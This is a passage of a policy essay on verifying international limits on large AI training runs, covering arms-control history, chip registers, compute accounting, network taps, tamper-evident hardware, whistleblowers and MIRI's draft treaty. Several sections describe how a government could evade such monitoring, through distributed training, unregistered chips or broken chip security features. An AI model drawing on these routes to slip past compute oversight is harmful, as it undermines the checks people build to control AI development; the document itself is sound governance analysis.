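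| Advantage leaked by perfect monitoring | Lowest detection chance that deters cheating | Highest detection chance that is safe | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 100% | Yes |
| 20 | 36% | 100% | Yes |
| 40 | 42% | 55% | Yes |
| 60 | 50% | 37% | No |

In the model, states can always reach a deal if monitoring leaks no sensitive information, however tempting it is to cheat. A state that learns of a rival's violation at once can respond just as it would have without a deal, so it loses nothing by signing. This result is more hopeful than Guzman's prediction that high stakes discourage tribunals, and it suggests that the stakes of frontier AI do not by themselves rule out monitoring.

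The result depends on two assumptions that fit weapons better than AI models. One is that a state can't arm very much before its rival can react. The other is that arming is a pure cost. Companies train large models partly because they expect to sell them, so a ban on training would save the two countries less than a ban on missiles would. The example agreement lets declared runs continue, so its savings would have to come mainly from sparing each government an emergency effort to catch up with a rival's secret model.

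### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was supporting his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see the palaces where he lived and to question the office that both hid the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

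Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the United States could have confirmed that Iraq had disarmed, and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about confirming disarmament is persuasive. The claim about the war is less so, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might have continued even after inspectors found no weapons in his palaces.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies could count them. Limits on aircraft and armies failed. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections. The Allies already knew from supervising Germany after 1918 that inspections could work, but Britain refused, largely because its military stores were low. It had promised to defend France against Germany,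 and inspectors would have discovered what one minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain wanted to hide this weakness, partly from France. A government with too few working AI chips might refuse monitoring for a similar reason.

The most useful case for the example agreement is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. American officials later realised that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would have had access to American stealth technology.

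In the second round, which began in 1985, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory. It also designed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments accepted that some violations might go undetected.

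This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the trade-off because the states and the weapons stayed the same. It doesn't fully isolate it, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds and wanted better relations anyway. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but we can't infer from it how often the trade-off was the decisive obstacle.

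### Where AI data centres fit

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to examine which technologies make the trade-off severe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a closer look exposes more secrets when integration is high.

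They applied these variables to 24 weapons technologies. Some changed so much over time that they count twice, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships. States often reached agreements but relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
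| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including the production of nuclear material. Some agreements had intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. Almost no agreements. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right box the "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing verification system. Anti-satellite weapons are also in this box, and three rounds of talks on them failed. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could reveal too much about other American uses of space.

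Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone as well, because the code of a military AI system will probably look much like civilian code and AI will be in use nearly everywhere. They recommend that states regulate what other states do with AI rather than what AI they possess. But their forecast covers military AI systems, not the data centres that train models, and the 24 technologies they study exclude components such as microprocessors. Whether data centres also belong in the dead zone therefore has to be argued separately.

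A large data centre is easy to recognise, but its purpose is much less obvious. AMC Insights (2026), an Uppsala University publication, points out that the same cluster of AI chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. The example agreement partly avoids this problem because it covers every training run above the threshold, whatever the model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea in a footnote. The interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles so that nobody had to tell civilian ones from military ones. That would have meant giving up cars and lorries, a much greater sacrifice than having to declare large training runs.

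Monitors would still have to tell a training run from other heavy computing, such as answering users' questions, and one large run from several small ones. Permitted and prohibited uses of a data centre are therefore moderately distinguishable under the example agreement, and would be much harder to tell apart under a ban on dangerous models.

Civilian and military uses of AI computing are clearly highly integrated. According to Daley, one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Someone monitoring it could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises training. That makes data centres more like warships than cyber weapons, though not by much. If so, the history of arms control suggests that states might accept restricted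 inspections but not free access.

A government could reduce the risk by moving secret work to separate buildings closed to monitors, but it could then hide an undeclared training run there. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran left a similar gap. Coe and Vaynman note that it provided thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for bombs. They defend this choice, arguing that Iran might have rejected anything stricter and that imperfect monitoring can be enough.

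States can also make a technology's military and civilian uses easier or harder to tell apart. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the Soviet Union's move to underground silos for its military missiles. Its space rockets still took off from well-known sites, so American analysts could tell the two apart. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make an AI agreement easier without waiting for better sensors, by having companies do large training runs at dedicated sites.

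### How doubt can feed on itself

Daley expects these difficulties to reinforce one another. A government that fears espionage limits what monitors may see, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's legislature, armed forces or intelligence agencies use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage. In the numerical example above, the lowest acceptable chance of detection would rise and the highest safe chance would fall.

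Better AI could make states more reluctant to be monitored, because software that can find a banned training run in a mass of records can also find other information in them. Regular summaries of chip use might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of failures might show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with much better software, so the inspected state has to guess what its records might eventually reveal. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder.

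Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that responding to doubt by demanding a higher standard is a political choice. The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year was political in this way. Each inspection would also have been an opportunity to spy.

Opponents of a complete test ban also pointed to cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. The method was real, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a violator would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and argued that any chance of it was too much. Supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Both sides used scientific evidence, but it couldn't settle how much risk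 of cheating to accept.

The drafters of an agreement on training runs would also have to decide how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to find, how reliably and how soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) sensibly classes the required degree of certainty as a political choice rather than an engineering problem. Daley warns that some demands for better monitoring would address real defects, while others would come from people who wanted to defeat the agreement.

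Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They argue that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off between transparency and security leads each country to refuse the monitoring that would satisfy the other's hawks. This seems true of hawks who want reassurance, but not of those who oppose any agreement, who would find another objection if monitoring became safer. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that both governments must be open to a deal before the details of enforcement matter. But according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book finds that domestic politics can also make arms control possible, when a change of leader or social unrest creates uncertainty.

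The loop is a plausible danger rather than an established pattern. In the missile talks of the 1980s, the United States reduced its demands once it considered having to meet them itself. The example agreement would also be reciprocal, which should discourage each government from asking for access it wouldn't grant.

### Releasing only the answer

The most promising reply is to build monitoring that shows whether a state is complying and reveals almost nothing else. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley sets a standard for such tools, which he calls filterability. The design of a monitoring channel and the institutions around it should separate information about compliance from everything else, so that nobody has to rely on inspectors to ignore what they see. The inspected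 state should also be able to check what the channel collected, kept and disclosed. Daley wants a technical body to test how much information leaks when a rival asks many questions or combines the answers with other data.

A sensor at a missile factory was an early attempt to let inspectors verify compliance without learning secrets. Nuclear scientists are still working on this problem for warheads, where a detailed measurement can confirm that a weapon is genuine but may also reveal how it works. The method in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) gives inspectors only the few particle counts they need to accept or reject a warhead.

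Researchers have proposed similar filters for data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records hashes of the traffic entering and leaving a site. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The inspected state keeps the data, and a separate secure cluster later checks it without showing it to the other side. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, would have both sides repeat declared computations on machines they each trust, then share the results under confidential and controlled conditions.

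The least intrusive monitoring tools may provide only limited information. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates live video tours of data centres as relatively invasive. It also describes a method that estimates a chip's location from how quickly the chip replies to trusted servers, which it rates as not invasive. But a chip's location doesn't show whether it is being used in an undeclared training run.

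Limiting how much information monitoring can leak protects a model much better than it protects a strategic secret. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that examines private files inside protected hardware and gives signed answers without releasing the files. A limit on questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits a session, or roughly the information in 80 yes-or-no answers. One session a day would leak about 29,000 bits a year, far too few to steal a large model, whose parameters take up trillions of bits. But a single bit could reveal whether a site does military work.

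Daley also cites recent experiments on minimal disclosure, in which researchers measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. This is real progress over a promise of discretion, but it does not show that a complete monitoring system would protect secrets from a hostile state. Such a state could combine the answers from many tasks with satellite images, power records and spies' reports, and filtering the monitoring system's answers cannot prevent this.

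Someone also has to operate the filter. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust the monitor to report violations and keep out spies, and the CIA's use of the UN inspections in Iraq is a discouraging precedent. The joint secretariat in the example agreement wouldn't be neutral. Audit records would let China check what data an American official in the secretariat had received from a Chinese data centre, but not what the official had noticed inside the building.

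## The case that large training runs can be monitored

Researchers who think monitoring can work mostly accept that inspectors may see more than they should. They argue that a frontier training run needs so many chips for so long that a government would struggle to hide one, even from monitors who see only part of what goes on in a data centre.

### How many chips, and for how long

An H100's peak speed is, more precisely, 990 trillion operations a second. If a run achieves 40 percent of that, which is a fairly cautious assumption, then

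time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 990 trillion × 0.4).

Sixteen chips would take about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips would complete a run a hundred times as large, 10²⁶ FLOP, in about 29 days.

| H100 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 128 | 7.5 months | 6 years | 63 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
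| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, monitors could ignore a university department with 16 H100 chips, which fit in two servers, because it would need 500 years to reach the limit. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is much harder to overlook. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would use about 70 megawatts.

A chip three times as fast would cut the times in the table by two thirds. Smaller runs may also matter more if compute becomes a less reliable indicator of what a model can do.

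Monitoring can be enough even if a secret run remains possible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they want monitoring to make cheating far more expensive, for instance by making a banned run take over 100 times as long. A 29-day run would then take eight years, about as long as it would take a violator with only 1,000 chips. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. They therefore have in mind much stricter agreements than the example agreement, but most of their methods would work for either.

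### Counting the chips

Monitoring would begin at the factories that make the most advanced AI chips. There are fewer than 20, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors could record each new chip before it left. Companies would then document every transfer, and a central register would list each chip's owner and location. At the data centre, inspectors would check serial numbers, install cameras and watch the gates so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. The START nuclear treaty provided for similar continuous monitoring.

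Inspectors can check the register without finding every chip. Suppose an operator has declared 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. If an inspector picks 300 entries at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is about 95 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Sampling can't find chips that were never registered, which is one of the main weaknesses of this approach. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and nobody tracked them centrally when they were sold. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. They think monitors could perhaps establish the location and ownership of many older chips. Sales records and intelligence would help, but some chips would probably stay hidden.

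A small gap in a country's chip register can matter. If a country had four million H100s and its register missed one percent, the missing 40,000 chips could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 73 days if they worked together. They would need two years to reach a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP. How complete the register must be therefore depends heavily on the threshold the parties set and how many chips they own.

Monitors would also look for undeclared sites, using satellite images of data centre and power plant construction, suppliers' records, financial audits and spies. But satellite images rarely show whether a data centre contains AI chips, and may not even distinguish it from another industrial building. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips, and to supplement this by searching for buildings. They think the search could work well if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. It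 would work less well if developers could use many smaller sites for one training run, a practice called distributed training.

### Checking what the chips did

Once monitors know where the chips are, operators have to declare what they use the chips for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud companies already record much of this information for commercial reasons, including chip-hours, the types of chip each customer uses, network layout, power draw and data traffic. Under the example agreement, an operator would report its large jobs in a common format, and monitors would check whether the report was true and complete.

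One such test, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, compares the work an operator has declared with the work its chips could have done. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If monitors can attribute more than 92 percent of those hours to other work or to idle time, the site did not have enough chip-hours left for a secret run above the threshold that year.

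That is a wide margin for one site, but if the same run were spread across forty such sites, it would use only 0.2 percent of the year's chip-hours, which is probably too little for physical measurements to detect. Distributed training therefore complicates both compute accounting and the search for hidden sites. Monitors would need other evidence that separate sites were not working on the same model.

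**Power and other physical measurements.** Large training runs draw a lot of power steadily for a long time, so electricity readings can reveal a big cluster and roughly indicate its total FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says these readings alone can't distinguish training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Sensors closer to the chips could do better. Baker and colleagues would look for declared jobs that ran unexpectedly slowly, chips that used more power than the jobs required, and detailed patterns of power use that didn't match the declaration.

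Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector measure a chip's power draw while reviewing the code it is running, to learn what permitted work looks like. After that, monitors would need only the power readings. Scher and Thiergart doubt that high-level measurements would be reliable against a determined government without this temporary access to code.

**Network traffic.** Devices called network taps can record samples of the data that chips exchange during training. Baker and colleagues would prefer to tap every connection between individual chips, but those connections carry terabytes a second and manufacturers often build them into proprietary hardware, which would have to be redesigned. Taps between servers are easier, but each would have to handle around 100 gigabytes a second and would miss what happened inside a server. At these speeds, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about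 ten seconds or less, so it would have to either keep only a sample or analyse the data as it passed.

Recording only the traffic that enters and leaves a site, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, requires far fewer devices. It also helps detect cooperation between sites, since any data they exchange has to leave one site and enter another. But the recordings are only raw evidence, which somebody would still have to compare with the operator's declaration and the rules.

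Re-running samples of a training run is the most direct way to test a declaration. During training, the developer's software saves copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals. The operator would give monitors hashes of these copies, the training data and the code, which would let monitors detect any later changes without seeing the contents. The monitors would then choose a few intervals at random. For each interval, a data centre that both governments trusted would load the parameters saved at the start, repeat the training steps and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two should match, apart from small differences caused by the hardware.

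A match shows that the declared computation leads to the declared model. It doesn't fully prove that the operator performed that computation, because someone might fabricate a plausible record. Baker and colleagues propose further tests for fabricated records, but say it is unclear which would be sufficient. Re-running works best with compute accounting, because re-running shows what the declared jobs were and the accounting shows whether the chips had time for anything else.

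**Security features in the chips.** Two security features, which some leading AI chips already have, could help to record a chip's work. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved basic software, which could produce a signed record of each job. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed test on private data without either seeing the other's data. Baker and colleagues consider these features the most transparent option because every other method has to infer a chip's activity from outside. They also warn that individual researchers with small budgets have broken security features made by large companies, and that manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after production. A government trying to break these features would have far more money than those researchers and would control the building where the chips were kept.

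Engineers could instead put a separate, simpler processor beside each AI chip and seal both in a case that reveals or prevents tampering. Supporters call these devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. The extra processor could log samples of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. The extra processor would not need to be fast, so both governments could examine its design more easily than that of an AI chip. Each government would still need to be confident that the other had not hidden anything in it.

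### Access in place of technology

Most of these tools need years of further work. Scher and Thiergart's most useful claim is that governments could often make up for this by giving inspectors more physical access. In the simplest example, reliable location verification built into chips would be convenient, but inspectors could do much the same job almost immediately with cameras and a register of chips.

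Under one proposal, operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128. Chips in the same group could exchange data quickly, but the connections between groups would be too slow for them to train a large model together. Those connections would still be fast enough to send and receive text, so operators could go on answering users' questions. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment and leave cameras to make sure nobody changed them. They would not need to see any code.

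The limit is attractive because a group of 128 H100s working alone would need 63 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, as the table shows. However, it might prevent operators from serving images and video, which involve much more data than text, and it might be less effective against new training methods if they need less communication. In the example agreement, the limit would suit data centres that had declared no large runs. Those with declared runs would need fast connections and therefore closer monitoring.

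If the governments trusted none of these methods, they could still fall back on two harsher ones described in *The Closing Window* (2026). The first is to give each other full visibility into what every AI chip is doing, which would expose the secrets that make governments reluctant to accept monitoring. The second is to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Confirming this takes very little technology, but the owners would lose all the income and services that the chips provide.

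Scher and Thiergart's claim seems technically sound but is politically weaker. They assume that all the major powers have strong political will, comparable to that of the United States after the September 11 attacks. Without it, more physical access may be harder to obtain than better technology. But the claim does imply that if a crisis suddenly created that will, governments could start without waiting for perfect devices.

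### Staff as an independent check

A secret training run would also involve many people who might notice signs of it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three prominent models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These totals probably leave out many builders, maintenance staff and suppliers' employees.

Under a whistleblower programme, staff could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared, so they could recognise false statements. Monitors would meet them regularly in person, which would make it harder for the employer to silence them, and could offer rewards for accurate reports. Interviews might also catch people who meant to reveal nothing, if their accounts were inconsistent. To protect other secrets, the parties would agree to limit both whistleblower reports and interviews to a narrow list of subjects.

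These methods need little new technology, and they can expose attempts to defeat the technical methods, since tampering with chips or falsifying records also requires people. But their success is hard to predict. A government could limit knowledge of a secret run to a small group of trusted staff, and anyone who revealed it might face prison unless the agreement effectively protected them. As AI systems take over more of AI research, fewer people will need to know about such a run.

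### How strong the combination is

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, set out to discover whether these methods could cover every route to a violation. They drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and they considered only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Monitors would have four tasks:

- confirm that operators really did the work they declared;
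- confirm that the declared work followed the rules;
- confirm that declared data centres did no other large jobs;
- confirm that no large clusters were hidden elsewhere.

The example agreement makes the second task fairly easy, because monitors need to know only how large a declared run was and whether its operator followed the monitoring rules. Monitors must still do the other three tasks, because a violator will choose whichever route is least likely to be detected. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres is therefore of limited use if hidden clusters are easy to build.

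Baker and colleagues group the methods into six "layers". Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle perform all four tasks without the others.

| Layer | Evidence it could provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each job | Governments may be able to defeat them, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
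| Physical sensors and re-running | A comparison of actual and declared work | Limited precision and unsolved software problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted messages and data obtained by hacking | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

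They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, which is encouraging but far from showing that the answers work in practice. They expect that governments could get around the three technical layers until researchers and manufacturers make substantial progress. The six layers are also not fully independent. Network taps and physical sensors may both depend on a trusted data centre to analyse the results, so a failure there could disable two layers at once.

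*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack of Oxford and 26 co-authors, reaches a similar conclusion from deliberately unfavourable assumptions. It assumes that developers can train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms quickly make each chip more useful, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. Harack and his colleagues conclude that, under these conditions, states could not adequately verify rules on data-centre computing today, but expect that they could after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they predict only limited verification even after five years.

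The study outlines two technical systems. One uses the confidential-computing features in existing chips, and the other adds new recording devices to the network. In both, the operator commits to a record of its computations, and a neutral data centre later tests the hidden data and releases only the result. The two governments would have to build and guard this data centre together. Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether anyone can build one secure enough, or how long it would take. This is the most serious gap in their plan, since both systems need the data centre.

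The three studies come from overlapping groups of people, so their conclusions are not independent. Miles Brundage is an author of two of them, Scher also contributed to Harack's, and Baker and colleagues thank Harack, Scher and Thiergart for comments. The shared conclusion is still useful because the studies discuss their weak points openly, but it mostly shows what a fairly small group of specialists considers possible.

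Harack and colleagues think existing chip features might support a quick, limited system, though they list the security of those features as an open question. Scher and Thiergart, however, think current chips are probably too insecure to resist a capable government, and Baker and colleagues expect the same of the next generation. The sceptics have the better evidence, because researchers have often broken such features.

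The studies also disagree about how much monitors can rely on staff. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers and interviews as complete layers of monitoring, though of uncertain strength. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective, while Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable for an agreement to rely on them alone. That caution seems right for the example agreement, because the accused would be a powerful government with strong reasons to keep its staff quiet. A single credible witness could still tell monitors where to look.

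The largest practical difference between these studies is in how they treat small data centres. Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of chips and suggest that governments might start with an even higher limit. Harack and colleagues assume that monitoring must reach small sites, and Scher and Thiergart think this may be necessary. Whether it is necessary depends mainly on how well training works when it is distributed across many sites. If it works well, monitors will have many more buildings to visit and much smaller discrepancies to find.

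### Years and money

The estimates of preparation time vary widely because they refer to different parts of the system.

| What governments would prepare | Estimated time | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register, site inspections and chip counts | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Remote checks of chip location | 2 to 4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
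| One type of FlexHEG for existing chips | Under 2 years to design and test, then time to install | Scher and Thiergart |
| Comparable security inside new AI chips | About 3 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Emergency system for a few key data centres | About 1 year | Harack and colleagues |
| Stronger system covering more chips | 1 to 3 years | Harack and colleagues |

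The estimate of "several months" for outside devices covers only designing, making and installing equipment with a narrow purpose. A working system would also need inspections, a neutral data centre and agreement between the governments. All the shorter estimates assume intense effort, so they run from when governments begin the work. Baker and colleagues offer no comparable timetable, but they recommend pilot projects, then attacks by expert teams to find weaknesses, and only then mass production.

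Costs are harder to estimate. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is a strong reason to prefer equipment that can be added to existing chips. Precise monitoring might still require a sensor or network tap for each chip, and so millions of devices. Using one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Baker and colleagues list far smaller sums for research, with $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEGs in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware after a 2025 announcement.

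### Prototypes and the July 2026 call

By 2026, researchers had begun to build some of this equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system for re-running declared work, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo, a hardware firm, is also working on power analysis and on ways to confirm that an operator has erased a chip's memory. Because it develops these tools, it has an interest in their success.

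Lucid Computing, a startup whose work Amodo describes alongside its own, is running a more demanding test. It has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The field needs this kind of evidence most, because a suspicious government has little use for a monitoring tool that works only when the operator is honest.

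Measurement of individual chips has advanced too. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports measurements of the electric current that an H200 drew, recorded with Amodo's sensors. It also cites a set of such recordings that covers training, ordinary use of models, non-AI work, and training hidden inside jobs declared as something else. Researchers can use recordings like these to measure how often a method misses a violation. But the prototypes involve single chips and racks, and a national system would have to work across millions of chips in buildings controlled by a hostile government.

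On July 28, 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Willison (2026), it had 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Nolan (2026) also reported that senior executives had signed.

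The signatories worried that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* explains that they wanted the tools ready before they were needed, but did not ask for an immediate pause. Their call makes it harder to argue that AI companies would refuse all monitoring. However, it doesn't commit any company to open its data centres, and it went to only one of the two governments that the example agreement needs.

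Some people who have doubts about slowing AI down also support the tools. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they were unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its downsides. They still recommended that the United States speed up work on verification technology, because if pacing ever became necessary, their preferred approach to it would be impossible without preparation.

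## Proposals for a strong international agency

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart wrote their study of monitoring, has also drafted an agreement that would use most of those methods. It goes much further than the example agreement. States would stop training more capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades, and could use force against a government that kept training them.

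MIRI wants to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows how to align such a system with human values, so building one soon could lead to human extinction. They say many experts put the risk at about 10 percent, and they think even that would justify a halt. They note that governments already require the nuclear industry to take strict precautions against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

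Governments that accepted this argument would have much less reason to refuse monitoring, since avoiding a 10 percent chance of extinction would matter more than protecting almost any secret from inspectors. But both governments would have to accept it, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### Who sits on the council

The draft exists in several versions. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described an early version in which a new international body would inspect data centres much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a similar agency under a council of 15 states. The November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues contains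 the latest full text, and its council has only two members, the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) kept the two-member council in a conference version with the same title, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that the council would act by unanimous consensus.

| | Website draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, which may admit others |
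| Vote to order a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Permission for medium-sized training runs | The agency can refuse, but 30 days of silence counts as approval | An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve in writing |
| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it unless it finds a violation | The agency shares it with both governments |

Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that it reflects who has power over AI and can change the rules quickly. Notes to the website draft suggest another reason, since they warn that states might not trust an international organisation to act independently of its most powerful members. The November version puts the two most powerful members in charge, which removes that worry for them.

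The November draft calls the agency the Coalition Technical Body and still gives it considerable powers of its own. It can pause a training run if it finds the results alarming, and nobody may move AI chips without its approval. In an emergency, its director-general can change the compute thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council accepts it. However, either council member can veto the agency's decisions.

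### What the parties would promise

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments must report runs above 10²² FLOP to the agency before they start. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must move to a declared site within 120 days. Governments must register each such cluster's location and chips and update the register at least every 90 days.

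This is a low ceiling. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling. People could keep using those models but could not train any of them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The example agreement would let a company train a model with a hundred times as much computation as MIRI's ceiling allows, as long as it declared the run.

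The ban on new large models is harder to evade with a small cluster than the lower limits are. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only six months to reach 10²³ and 18 days to reach 10²². Scher and colleagues give about a week for 10²², which would require the chips to run at full speed. For small clusters, compliance with the duty to report and the limit on further training would therefore depend mostly on national police and honest owners.

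Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show the agency all its training code and data. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away, but the agency would have to pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments unfiltered, which is nearly the opposite of Daley's filterability. Sharing this information would matter less than in the example agreement, because the permitted models would be small and nobody could lawfully use the information to build a large one. A government secretly planning to leave the agreement could still find the information useful.

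The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep giving the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. The problem would be far worse if progress is as fast as MIRI's December 2025 post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests. Inspectors would therefore interview researchers and work inside some companies to check that nobody was developing better training methods. Scher calls this monitoring one of the plan's weak points and expects it to become much harder once AI systems do most AI research, because inspectors could no longer focus on a few thousand people.

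### One accusation, step by step

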